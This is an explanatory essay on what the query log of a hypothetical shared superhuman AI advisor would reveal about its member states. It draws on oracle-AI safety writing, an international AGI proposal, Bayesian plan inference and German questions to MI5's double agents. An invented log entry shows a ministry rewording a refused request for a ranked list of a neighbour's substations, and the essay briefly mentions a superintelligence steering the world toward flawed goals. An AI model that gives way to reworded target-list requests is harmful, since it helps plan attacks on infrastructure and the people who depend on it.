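# What the questions put to a shared superhuman AI advisor reveal about those who ask them

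## What is a query log of a shared AI advisor, and who could read it?

A query log is a record of the questions people put to a computer system, including who asked them and when. Search engines and chatbot companies keep such logs. The log discussed here would belong to the advisor, an AI nobody has built yet that would answer questions far better than any human expert. Several states or organisations would share the advisor, and those with the right to question it are called members. Even if the advisor gives every answer in confidence, other members may learn a good deal from the questions alone, because people ask about what they care about, what worries them and what they are thinking of doing.

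Members would probably share an advisor because none of them trusted another to own it alone. Because of that distrust, each member would want its own questions in the log kept private, but would also like some assurance that no other member is asking how to attack it.

### An AI that only answers

Researchers call a question-answering AI of this kind an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define it as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". They worried that a superintelligent system, meaning one well beyond human intelligence, would have great power to steer the future towards its own goals, which might be flawed. A system that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do this. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic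 Risks* (2025), which cites the 2012 paper, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own.

If the advisor behaves perfectly, whoever chooses the questions holds the power, because the advisor does nothing until asked. The same system could help a health ministry find a vaccine or help a military find a rival's submarines, depending entirely on what each asked.

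*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the range of opinion on how much power superintelligence would give a state. Some writers think that the first state to reach it could take over the world, and some fear that this state could locate and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would remove the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even against a superintelligence, and other sceptics expect espionage to end any lead quickly. Even if the sceptics are right about the submarines, as they may well be, a member with the advisor's help would presumably plan and bargain better than one without it, so the right to ask would be worth having on either view.

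Rendall and colleagues also argue that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes and missiles, and that estimates of them are imprecise, so two sides can reach quite different conclusions about who is stronger. A rival's questions to the advisor would be one of the few pieces of hard evidence about what that rival was doing with AI, so intelligence services would badly want to read them.

### What governments have now

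Governments already use AI on a large scale. The US defence department is opening ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Its platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). In September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor", made up of 32 specialised AI advisors that assess policies and legislation and make recommendations (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*).

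Each of these systems serves one government. No jointly controlled superhuman advisor exists, only proposals for one. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, sets out a fairly concrete plan for several governments to build AGI together, and then superintelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.) The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founding member would, if the engineering allows, hold part of the encrypted model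 weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The author expects many of these details to be wrong.

The draft treaty attached to the plan covers ownership, votes and the sale of access, but not who may read what members ask. Major decisions, such as the choice of developer and the release of the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The handling of queries isn't on the list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. This omission is a minor fault in a plan about how to build the system, but whoever runs the servers will decide who reads the log if the founders don't.

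### What goes into the log

A log can hold much more than a list of questions. The invented entries below all come from one member on one night.

| Field | Entry in the log | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How long can a power grid run after losing its largest transformers?" | The subject is sudden loss of equipment, as opposed to cost or upkeep |
| Asker | The member's defence ministry | The interest is probably military |
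| Time | Ten past two in the morning, two days after a border clash | The clash probably prompted the question, and somebody is in a hurry |
| Follow-ups | "And if replacements can't arrive by sea?" | The asker has a blockade in mind |
| Attached files | A map of forty substations, all in the neighbouring country | The grid in question is the neighbour's |
| Refused requests | A request to rank the substations by the damage their loss would do, which the advisor declined and the asker reworded twice | The asker wanted a target list, or something very like one, and didn't give up easily |

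Up to the fourth row, the log fits a frightened defender as well as an attacker, because a ministry that feared for its own grid would ask the same things at the same hour for the same reason. The map shows which grid the ministry has in mind. If it were a map of the member's own substations, even the refused request would look fairly innocent, since a defender also needs to know what to guard first.

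Attached files are likely to be the most revealing field in the log, and the hardest for a member to do without. A member that wants specific advice on its budget or coastline has to supply the figures or charts, so the better the advice it seeks, the more it puts into the log. The Emirati system, for example, analyses the subjects that come before the Cabinet, including programmes, policies and legislation, so a full log of its work would come close to a copy of the Cabinet's agenda. The Dubai Media Office lists the confidentiality of those matters among the system's core principles.

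Follow-up questions can let a reader who sees only the questions, in order, work out roughly what the advisor said in between. For example, somebody who asks about replacements arriving by sea has probably just learned that the grid will need replacements.

Even one entry can cause trouble. In November 2026 a British newspaper published photographs that revealed a request to ChatGPT about a speech by the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The government confirmed that an aide had asked for feedback on a draft but said it had not used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*. The question made the news even though, by the government's account, the answer changed nothing. The stakes were low, and the photographs exposed only a single exchange, whereas a log would hold thousands.

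### Priorities, vulnerabilities and planned moves

A reader could hope to learn three kinds of things from the log, and it helps to separate them because they require different evidence.

A priority is a subject that a member cares about enough to spend effort on. Readers of the log would judge it mainly by volume and timing, such as forty questions about desalination in a month after two in the whole previous year. The evidence is stronger if questions are limited, for example by a quota, because each question about desalination then uses up one that the member could have asked about something else. Without a limit, some questions will be idle curiosity.

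A vulnerability is a weakness that another party could exploit. A member's queries may reveal a weakness in the world, such as a grid with no spare transformers, or a gap in the member's own knowledge, since people mostly ask about things they haven't worked out. The second kind should be common with an advisor far better than human experts, because members would tend to bring it problems their own staff couldn't solve. A log of those problems would indicate where the staff fall short.

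A planned move is an action that a member is preparing or seriously considering but has not announced. It is the hardest of the three to infer from a log, because governments plan for contingencies and so ask about many actions they will never take.

The three also stay useful to a rival for different lengths of time. A rival that learns of a vulnerability can use that knowledge until the member fixes the weakness, which may take years for a power grid. Knowledge of a planned move may be worth more than everything else in the log, because the rival can act first, but it becomes worthless once the member acts or drops the plan.

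### Who could read it

A log reader is anyone who draws inferences from the query log, and there are four sorts to consider.

Rival members have the strongest motive to read the log. The rules might allow them to, or they might steal it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a clandestine cyberattack had already compromised it. Similarly, a member could not be sure that a supposedly secret log was hidden from its rivals. Rivals also have a great deal of other information from satellites, spies and trade figures, so a question that means nothing to a stranger may supply what they were missing.

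In any ordinary design, the operator can also read the questions, because its machines have to process them. The operator may be several parties. Under the Forethought plan, one or more private companies would develop the system under contract, and half of the computing would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the advisor ran on those machines, a company's engineers and a host government might each be able to read the log. A member that trusts the organisation would need to trust all of these parties as well.

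An inspector reads the log for a stated purpose, such as checking that no member has asked for help with a banned weapon. The closest proposals concern oversight within a single government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for transparency provisions and auditing technology so that other branches of government can monitor officials' use of AI. This only partly applies to an advisor shared by several states. A legislature and the ministry it audits are bound by the same constitution, and a court can settle their disputes. An international inspector would have a nationality, or a staff with nationalities, and each member would wonder whether what they read was being passed to their home governments.

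The last group of possible readers is the public. If the log were public, journalists, bond traders and foreign intelligence services could all read it, including the services of states that aren't members, even though most citizens would never open it. AIs could read it too. Unless the rules forbid it, a member could paste a rival's published questions into the advisor itself, the most capable reader available, and ask what the rival is up to.

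### Four rules for publishing

A publication rule decides what the public can see, and therefore what rival members can get without stealing it. It makes little difference to the operator, who already has the whole log, or to an inspector with a mandate to read it.

The members could publish every question and answer. Everyone would then benefit from every answer, and nobody would gain a private advantage by asking. But this would also release answers that should stay secret, such as how to make a new pathogen, and members would presumably not ask sensitive questions.

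They could publish nothing, which is how confidential advice normally works. This protects members from one another as long as the operator is honest and the security holds, but it gives them no assurance about what the others are asking.

Publishing only the answers spreads the knowledge but doesn't fully protect the asker. It withholds the asker's name, the time of the query and the map, but readers can easily guess the question behind an answer that opens with how long it takes to replace large transformers.

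Under the remaining rule, question-only publication, the operator publishes members' questions and withholds the advisor's answers. Everyone can then see what kind of help the others are seeking, while dangerous knowledge stays with the member that asked for it. This limits the spread of that knowledge but doesn't help if the asker is the member likely to misuse it. Nobody appears to have proposed this rule for a shared AI advisor, and its merits depend on how much readers can infer from questions and how askers behave once they know others are looking.

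The rule also leaves much unspecified. "The questions" might mean the wording alone or every field in the table above, including the map. Omitting the asker's name would protect members somewhat, but with only nine or ten members, the wording would often reveal who asked. A year's delay would protect most planned moves but few vulnerabilities. Refused requests are awkward under any version of the rule, because there is no answer to withhold and they are probably the entries other members would most like to see.

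## How can a question give away a plan when the answer is withheld?

People in government probably seek information most often because they have a decision to make and the answer might change it. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the benefit of learning something before making a choice. When a member spends time, money or part of a quota on a question, an observer can infer what kinds of decision would make the answer worth having. Withholding the answer does little to prevent this, because the asker didn't have the answer either when it decided to ask.

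Suppose Member A is considering a naval blockade of Member B. The blockade would work if B's fuel would run out within two months, and fail if B could hold out longer. A values success at 10, failure at −20 and leaving B alone at 0. A thinks the two cases are equally likely, so a blockade has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 20) = −5, and A leaves B alone. If A could find out about the fuel first, it would blockade only if the blockade would work, which raises its expected value to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The answer is therefore worth 5 to A, but it would be worth nothing to a government that would leave B alone whatever it learned.

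Military staffs routinely turn plans into questions. Brown, Santos and Bell, in *Knowledge Acquisition for Adversary Course of Action Prediction Models*, describe the four-step process that American planners used in the early 2000s to work out what an enemy might do. In each of the first three steps, the staff listed the gaps in what they knew. In the last, they drew up the initial collection requirements, which are written instructions telling an intelligence service what information to gather. Anyone who read those lists would have a fair outline of the operation the staff had in mind. Brown and colleagues wanted software that could infer an enemy commander's intentions from movements and activities. They mention that earlier systems had analysed computer users' information queries to infer what the users were trying to do.

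A question doesn't always point to a decision. The philosopher Daniel Hoek, in *Questions in Action* (2022), bases a theory of belief on the idea that choices raise questions and that people act on their answers. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal reply in *Idle Questions* that Hoek ties belief too rigidly to action. Anyone reading the advisor's logs would face a practical version of this problem, because officials also ask questions out of curiosity or habit, or to fill in a box on a form.

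Some questions aren't requests for information. *DRInQ* (2026), a study of implied meaning in conversation, points out that people also use questions to insult, warn or invite. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024) describes a test for such cases, which compares how likely a speaker would be to ask the question if they wanted an answer with how likely they would be to ask it if they wanted to make a point. Someone seeking information is unlikely to ask a question whose answer is obvious to everyone, so such a question is probably rhetorical. Nobody has much reason to warn or insult a machine in private, so most questions in a confidential log would be real requests. Once rivals could read the log, a member might intend some of its questions for them.

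### Five signals

The subject of a question is the easiest signal to read but usually the weakest, because most subjects bear on many decisions. A finance ministry that asks about oil prices could be planning almost anything. If it asks how foreign courts would treat its bonds after a change of currency, few decisions would explain the question, and the obvious one is leaving a currency union. Anyone trying to infer a plan also has to know what the asker normally asks about. Vandepeer (2016), in *Question-Asking in Intelligence Analysis*, observes that agencies working on the same problem ask different questions, depending on their specialisms and what they think their customers want to know. A question about smallpox vaccine is routine from a health ministry but rather alarming from a defence ministry that has never raised the subject.

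The level of detail reveals more, because people tend to specify only the details their decision depends on. "Can heavy vehicles cross the river?" could come from a haulage regulator. "Can the road bridge carry 65 tonnes in March?" is harder to explain innocently, because 65 tonnes is about the weight of a heavy battle tank and well above the usual limit for lorries. A threshold like this is often the point at which the asker would decide differently.

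Even so, a precise figure can be incidental. *Why do you ask?*, by Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, describes a 1979 study by the psychologist Herbert Clark. Researchers telephoned liquor merchants and asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. When callers first said they had $5 to spend, merchants tended to answer just yes or no. Merchants more often gave the exact price to callers who first said they wanted to buy some bourbon, because those callers had given them no reason to treat the $5 as a budget.

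A question also contains presuppositions, or unstated assumptions. "Should we close our embassy in B?" leaves the decision open, while "How quickly can we close our embassy in B?" suggests that somebody has already decided to close it. *Polar questions in Dutch Sign Language (NGT)* explains that across languages the grammatical form of a yes-no question also depends partly on what the speaker already believes. In one of its examples, a woman waiting outside a cinema says "Mary is coming as well, isn't she?", which makes sense only if she expected Mary. For a government, leaking a fact may be more serious. If A asks how deep B's second tunnel runs, and B has only ever admitted to one, B learns from the question that A has a source. Presuppositions can also mislead, because planners often write "when" where they mean "if".

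The order and timing of questions can show how far a plan has progressed. A ministry that asks in January whether seizing a port would be legal, in March how many tugs the port has, and in April about the tides in the second week of May appears to have moved from deciding whether to seize the port to deciding when. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, the computer scientists Ramírez and Geffner give a small example unusually similar to a log of questions without answers. A man is searching three drawers for item A, item B or both, and an observer sees which drawers he opens but not what he finds. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is in drawer 1 with probability 0.1, in drawer 2 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 3 with probability 0.3. When the man opens a drawer that holds an item, he overlooks the item one time in five.

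He opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Someone looking for B would be unlikely to start with drawer 1, so he is probably looking for A. His return to drawer 1 suggests that he didn't find A in either drawer and thinks he may have missed it the first time. Ramírez and Geffner's method raises the probability that he wants only A from 0.40 to 0.53, and lowers the probability that he wants only B from 0.40 to 0.31. These are modest changes for three observations, and changes of this size would be typical when several plans call for the same questions.

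Questions that stop, or never come, are the hardest of these signals to use. If A has asked every week for a year about the reliability of B's grain exports and then stops, it may have found another supplier, made its decision or merely lost the official who used to ask. A reader can infer much more from silence if they know which questions were available. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with a game in which a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale hid behind four gates. One player had to find a particular animal and could ask one question from a menu of "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" and "animal?". The other player, who could see all the animals, then opened one gate. Taken literally, "dog?" fits the dalmatian and the poodle equally well. Players strongly preferred to reveal the poodle, because anyone who wanted the dalmatian could have asked for it by name. This was usually the right choice,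 since players looking for the poodle did mostly ask "dog?".

An advisor that takes any question has no fixed list to choose from, so someone reading the log can't be sure which questions a member considered but didn't ask. Staff may also avoid a question for internal reasons. Vandepeer contrasts "Why is threat X so effective?", which is safe to ask in a hierarchy, with "Why are we so ineffective at dealing with threat X?", which may be more useful but can be unwelcome. If a log has no questions of the second kind, the reason might only be that staff feared the minister's reaction.

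Roundabout questions can hint at the question someone is avoiding. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* describes a listener who works out the speaker's plan, notices that an easier plan would have reached the same goal, and looks for some further goal, such as avoiding a topic. By the same reasoning, if someone asked six questions about currents, marine insurance and harbour tugs when one question about closing a port would have done, a listener might infer that they were avoiding the direct question.

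### From a question to a probability

All five signals work in the same way: each is evidence only so far as it would be more common under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form it compares two explanations at a time:

odds after the question = odds before the question × likelihood ratio

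The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the question is under one explanation than under the other. The odds before the question come from the base rate, which is how common each kind of plan is.

The example of A and B can be extended with invented probabilities. A log reader considers three explanations for whatever A asks: routine planning (0.90), preparing sanctions against B (0.08) or preparing a blockade of B (0.02). A asks how long B's fuel would last if imports stopped. The reader puts the probability of this question at 0.05 if A is doing routine planning, 0.40 if it is preparing sanctions and 0.50 if it is preparing a blockade. A then asks how fast B could clear sea mines from its harbours, and for this question the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30.

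Against routine planning, a blockade starts at odds of 2 to 90, or 1 to 45. The fuel question is ten times as probable from a blockade planner (0.50 against 0.05), so the odds become 10 to 45. The mines question is thirty times as probable (0.30 against 0.01), which makes them 300 to 45, or nearly 7 to 1 in favour of a blockade. Against sanctions, a blockade starts at 1 to 4. The fuel question barely changes the odds, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, but the mines question, with a ratio of 15, raises them to nearly 5 to 1 in favour. Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by its likelihood, then rescaling the three results so that they add up to 1, gives the probabilities.

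| Explanation | Before any question | Chance of asking about fuel | After the fuel question | Chance of asking about mines | After both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine planning | 90% | 5% | 51.7% | 1% | 11.0% |
| Sanctions | 8% | 40% | 36.8% | 2% | 15.6% |
| Blockade | 2% | 50% | 11.5% | 30% | 73.3% |

The fuel question raises the probability of sanctions the most, from 8% to 37%, because anyone planning to squeeze B's economy would want to know about fuel. It suggests hostility but doesn't show what kind. The mines question helps distinguish a blockade from sanctions, which don't involve mines. Only 30% of blockade planners would ask it, but it is still strong evidence because almost nobody else would. On its own, it would raise the probability of a blockade from 2% to 36%, and combined with the fuel question it raises it above 50%.

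The same arithmetic shows how much a reader can learn from silence. If a month passed without a fuel question from A, the probabilities above would lower the reader's estimate of a blockade from 2% to 1.1%. This drop is much smaller than the rise after a question, because half of all blockade planners would have stayed silent too.

The false alarm rate for a reader who reached 73% depends heavily on the invented figures. It also depends on the assumption, used in the multiplication, that the two questions are independent given the plan. That is, once the reader has settled on an explanation, knowing that A asked about fuel makes it neither more nor less likely that A also asked about mines.

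The assumption fails most clearly when one question rewords the other. Suppose A asks how long B's fuel would last and then asks on what date B would run out. The second question adds almost no information, so the probability of a blockade should stay at about 11.5%. A reader who multiplied by the fuel likelihoods again would count the same evidence twice and get 25% for a blockade and 64% for sanctions.

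Something other than a blockade plan could connect the questions about fuel and mines. A staff college might set an exercise on B's sea trade that raised both. The advisor's own answer might also connect them. If its answer about fuel mentioned that B's harbours were easy to mine, a routine planner who read it would be far more likely than 1 in 100 to ask about mines next. A reader who couldn't see that answer wouldn't know to allow for this. The reader should estimate how probable the second question is under each explanation, given that A has already asked the first. For related questions this usually brings the likelihood ratios closer to 1, so treating the questions as independent overstates the evidence. Readers of a log without answers would constantly be tempted to make this error, because the answers connect many follow-up questions to earlier ones.

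Now suppose that B, not A, asks how long B's fuel would last. The wording is almost the same, but the question no longer suggests that the asker is planning a blockade. It is weak evidence that B is planning to attack A, because an attacker would expect retaliation and want to check its own supplies, but a prudent government with no such plan might ask too. If B would ask with probability 0.50 when planning an attack and 0.40 when not, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and a 2% probability that B is planning an attack rises only to about 2.5%.

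B's question does reveal a vulnerability, its dependence on imported fuel. Keeping the answer confidential may not help B much, because a rival member that has read the question can ask the advisor the same thing. What readers infer also depends heavily on whether they know who asked. If the log omits the name, readers may think A was asking about B's weakness when B was asking about its own, and they will wrongly suspect A.

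### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody has data on how often blockade planners ask about sea mines, so someone reading a real log would have to estimate such likelihoods. People make estimates like this constantly without noticing. In the model that Hawkins and colleagues proposed to explain their animal game, the asker has a private goal and favours questions likely to yield a lot of information about it for little effort. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the question. The probability of a goal given the question is proportional to the probability of the question given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal. The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with what players did when they had to choose a gate. The correlation was 0.80 for a rival model in which the listener took each question at face value.

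Later work by some of the same researchers assumes that the questioner has a decision to make, rather than a wish to know a fact, which is closer to a member's situation. In their standard example, a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) put thirty scenarios like this to people. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, report that 52% of the replies offered the option that best suited the customer's likely purpose, such as the iced coffee, while 10% listed everything available and practically none offered only the Chardonnay. Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain why it was reasonable to offer an option like the iced coffee. About 43% of the explanations cited what the customer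 wanted or intended, 20% cited features that served the customer's purpose, such as being cold and non-alcoholic, and 21% said only that the drinks were similar. The researchers call this mild support for their account, which seems about right.

Context changes what people infer from a question, as it did for Clark's merchants. According to Linglib, an online library of linguistic models written as computer code, another related study used twelve pairs of scenarios. Each pair had the same question and alternatives but a different situation, and people mentioned the alternative that suited the situation significantly more often.

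Tsvilodub and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini, a language model that was small even in 2025, for parts of the listener's reasoning. In one version, it proposed goals the customer might have and estimated how likely someone with each goal would be to ask the question, which gave the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. This version was among the best at predicting people's replies, and did better than a single prompt asking the model to do all the reasoning at once. So a log reader wouldn't have to write out the possible plans and likelihoods by hand, as researchers once did. But the experiments measured agreement with human replies, not whether the model had guessed the customer's purpose correctly, and a café customer has no reason to hide what they want.

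Plan recognition, a branch of AI research on working out what somebody is trying to do from part of what they have done, gets its likelihoods by calculation. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describe the task as "planning in reverse". For each possible goal, their program calls an ordinary planning program twice. One call finds the cheapest plan that includes the steps the observer saw, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The extra cost is the cost of the first plan minus the cost of the second, and it determines how well the goal explains the steps:

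P(steps | goal) ÷ P(no such steps | goal) = e^(−β × extra cost)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks lower-cost plans. If reaching the goal without those steps would cost much more, the extra cost is strongly negative and the steps are very likely given that goal. If the steps waste effort, the extra cost is positive and they are unlikely given that goal. In the blockade example, a fleet that didn't know how fast B could clear mines would risk a serious failure, whereas a sanctions office loses nothing by not knowing.

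This method can often infer a goal from only a few steps. In one set of tests, a hacker attacking a group of servers had one of fifteen possible goals, each a combination of break-in, vandalism and theft. When the program was given only a tenth of the hacker's steps, about two out of eighteen, it narrowed the fifteen goals to an average of 1.8 most likely ones, and the true goal was always among them. With 30% of the steps, the average fell to 1.13. A puzzle in which somebody stacked lettered blocks to spell one of twenty words was harder. After a tenth of the moves, an average of six words were tied as most likely, and after half the moves, about two were.

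The observer in these tests had advantages that someone reading an advisor's logs would not have. It knew every possible goal and all the rules of the hacker's world, and nobody was trying to mislead it. It also treated every goal as equally likely in advance. A blockade with a prior probability of one in fifty needs much stronger evidence than a goal with a prior probability of one in fifteen. The method also needs a formal model of the world, which is much harder to write for a government's options than for a network of servers.

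Both kinds of research assume that the person being observed behaves fairly sensibly, and in particular looks for information where it is worth most to them. Economists have tested this through revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) worked out what a person's choices must look like if gathering information takes effort and the person does it in the best possible way. Roughly, the person must have learned most where information was worth most, so that swapping what they learned for one decision with what they learned for another could never raise their total payoff. In laboratory experiments with simple choices, people did adjust their attention to incentives as the theory requires.

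Caplin and Dean infer what people paid attention to from the choices they made, whereas a log reader wants to predict choices from attention. Their result makes it reasonable to expect that a member will ask more questions, and more careful ones, about decisions that matter more to it. But this support is weaker than it looks, because each laboratory subject gathers information for their own decision and gets their own reward. In a ministry, the official who types the question, the minister who decides and the taxpayer who pays may be three different people, and the official may ask forty questions about fisheries because fisheries is their job.

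### How much a log leaks

For comparing different logs, or different rules for publishing them, it helps to have one number for how much a log gives away. Information theory offers mutual information, which is the average amount by which seeing the log reduces a reader's uncertainty about the plan:

I(plan; log) = H(plan) − H(plan | log)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals the sum, over all possible plans, of each plan's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. H(plan | log) is the average uncertainty about the plan that remains after the reader has seen the log.

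The smallest possible log for the A and B example records only whether A asked the fuel question. Before seeing it, the reader has just 0.54 bits of uncertainty about A's plan, because routine planning is so probable. There is an 8.7% chance that A asked. If A did, the uncertainty rises to 1.38 bits, because the reader can no longer be fairly confident that A's planning is routine. If A didn't, it falls to 0.38 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.47 bits. The log therefore removes 0.07 bits on average, which is the mutual information and about an eighth of the reader's initial uncertainty.

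Mutual information is zero when the log would look the same whatever the plan, for example if every member sent the advisor an identical list of questions each morning. It can never exceed the reader's initial uncertainty, and deleting a field from the log, such as the asker's name or the attached files, can never increase it. The same log can leak different amounts to different readers, because a rival with good satellites, for example, starts with different probabilities than a newspaper does.

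The average can mislead a member deciding whether to ask. It gives a hint about fisheries policy the same weight as a hint about a war if both remove the same number of bits of uncertainty. It also includes all the months in which A is planning nothing against B and the log contains nothing of interest. If A is preparing a blockade, it will care much more about the month in which it asks about fuel and then about mines, when a reader's estimate could rise from 2% to 73%.

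## What have intelligence services learned from their adversaries' questions?

Nobody can check probabilities like these against a real advisor's log, but intelligence services have read their rivals' questions several times. Most were collection requirements sent to spies, and a query to the advisor would be much the same, except that it would go to a machine. The comparison is closest where the asker believed no outsider was reading, as a member with a confidential log would.

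### German questions to spies in Britain

During the Second World War MI5, Britain's security service, ran German spies as double agents, some of them prisoners and others volunteers. Germany believed they still worked for it and kept sending them questions by radio, in secret writing and at meetings in neutral countries. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee met every week to decide what the agents could say in reply. Its chairman wrote a report on the system for MI5 in 1945, later published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). The report lists seven aims for the system, and the fifth was to get evidence of the enemy's plans from the enemy's questions.

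He reasoned that the Germans would not ask many questions about the defences of southeast England if they planned to land in the southwest. He also thought that if they stopped asking about beach defences altogether, they must have given up on invasion. The second inference is weaker, because people also stop asking once they have their answers. MI5 could allow for this better than most people who study an adversary's questions, because it had written the answers itself.

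In 1941 and the first part of 1942 the Germans asked about 288 airfields, air force stations and bombing ranges, and about some 85 types of aircraft. By the autumn of 1942 they had also asked about 354 factories and firms. The index entries under B range from the Bristol Aeroplane Company to a brickworks in Llandudno. With so many targets, a reader could learn little from any one of them. A reader could learn more from changes in the questions and from knowing which German station had sent them.

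Each station tended to ask about particular subjects. Hamburg wanted daily weather reports and information about the air force, Brest was mainly concerned with sabotage, and Oslo showed little interest in military matters. Brussels concentrated at first on the Dungeness peninsula in Kent and the railway from Dover to Canterbury. A question about sabotage was therefore routine from Brest but might have meant something new from Hamburg.

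During the Battle of Britain in 1940, most German questions about airfields were about the positions and defences of fighter bases. In 1941, after Britain had begun its air offensive against the Continent, the questions shifted to bomber bases. The British can't have learned much from this change in German priorities, because they already knew that the Luftwaffe was attacking their fighter bases, and their own bombing raids explained the new interest in bomber bases.

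Questions about invasion were potentially more useful, because the British didn't know whether or when it would come. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans asked about defences in the southeast and east of England. In December they asked an agent code-named Snow about obstacles to airborne landings around Folkestone, including the height and spacing of the poles and the strength of the wire between them. They later asked whether the wire was electrified. Only somebody thinking about landing there would need such details. Yet Hitler had postponed the invasion indefinitely in September. Either a landing was still possible the following year, or nobody had told the people writing the questions to stop. Anyone relying on Snow's questions alone would have thought the danger more immediate than it was.

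### How the questions about food changed

The best-documented piece of reasoning in Masterman's report concerns food.

| Period | German questions about food | How British officers read them |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1940 | The location of depots, with a request that one agent arrange sabotage of food factories and warehouses | Germany was preparing to invade |
| Spring 1941 | Civilian rations of meat, butter, fat and eggs, and whether people could actually get them | Germany no longer expected a quick victory |
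| Summer 1941 | The amounts arriving from Canada, the United States and South America, and prices | Germany was relying on its blockade |
| Autumn and winter 1941–42 | Prices and shortages, but also the location of stores | Germany would tighten the blockade and probably not invade |

An invading army needs to know where the food is but has little use for the retail price of eggs. A country trying to starve another into surrender wants to know prices because they are a good guide to whether its blockade is working. The Germans even used an agent who was a domestic servant and could report little except prices and everyday inconveniences.

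In August 1941 officers on MI5's side sent a memorandum to Home Forces, the army command responsible for defending Britain. It cited the food questions and the Germans' anxiety about the safety of their agents, some of whom had been told to lie low. The officers inferred that Germany had given up any large-scale attack on Britain, at least for 1941, and was saving its agents for the following year. The inference was sound, but it mostly confirmed a view Home Forces had already reached on other evidence. Germany had also been fighting the Soviet Union for two months, which by itself made a landing in Britain unlikely.

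The questions of the following autumn and winter were harder to interpret, because the Germans went back to asking where the food was. They told one agent to investigate the "many underground food stores" in England and asked another about large stocks in Oxford. Officers dismissed the explanation that Germany wanted to bomb or sabotage the stores, because such attacks had never worked and food dumps made poor targets. They took more seriously the possibility that Germany might land an army in the spring of 1942, which would want to find the food, or perhaps contaminate it with persistent gas so that the British couldn't use it.

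The officers settled on the third explanation, a tighter blockade. Most of the other food questions fitted it, including those about shortages and deliveries from the United States. In January 1942 the food minister, Lord Woolton, announced that ships would have to leave convoy work to carry troops and supplies to distant fronts, which would encourage Germany to tighten the blockade. The Germans had also become anxious to know where British troops were going and how many parachutists Britain had, which suggested that they were starting to think about defence. The officers were right that no invasion would come in 1942. But the question about Oxford on its own would have suited an invader at least as well as a blockader, and they reached their answer by looking at the Germans' other questions.

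### What the Germans didn't know

From 1942 the questions also helped the British find gaps in German knowledge. The British had captured a German handbook on the British army, dated April 1942, and many of the questions looked like attempts to get information it lacked. By comparing the two, the British could see where the Germans were likely to believe a false answer. In July the Germans asked about an underground aircraft factory with nearly eight thousand workers, without knowing even roughly where it was.

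Some questions rested on false beliefs. Between March and July 1942 the Germans tried at least five times to find out about a "crusher" tank that didn't exist. In November 1944 they asked an agent for the London address of a uranium research institute under the physicist Lise Meitner, who was living in Stockholm. The question showed that German intelligence was interested in atomic research and knew very little about the Allied programme. But MI5 could tell how little the Germans knew only if it knew the truth itself, and most of its officers presumably didn't.

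The most valuable gap in German knowledge concerned the flying bombs that Germany began firing at London in June 1944. The Germans asked their agents where the bombs were landing, and British officers reasoned that the Germans depended on these reports to correct their aim. Most of the bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square, so the agents exaggerated the number falling in the north and west to make the Germans think they were overshooting and shorten the range further.

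When rockets followed in September, the agents reported the locations of real explosions in central London but paired them with the times of other rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Over four weeks in early 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, until it was well outside the London region. A captured German map, based on the agents' reports, placed the average near Charing Cross, where the British wanted the Germans to think it was.

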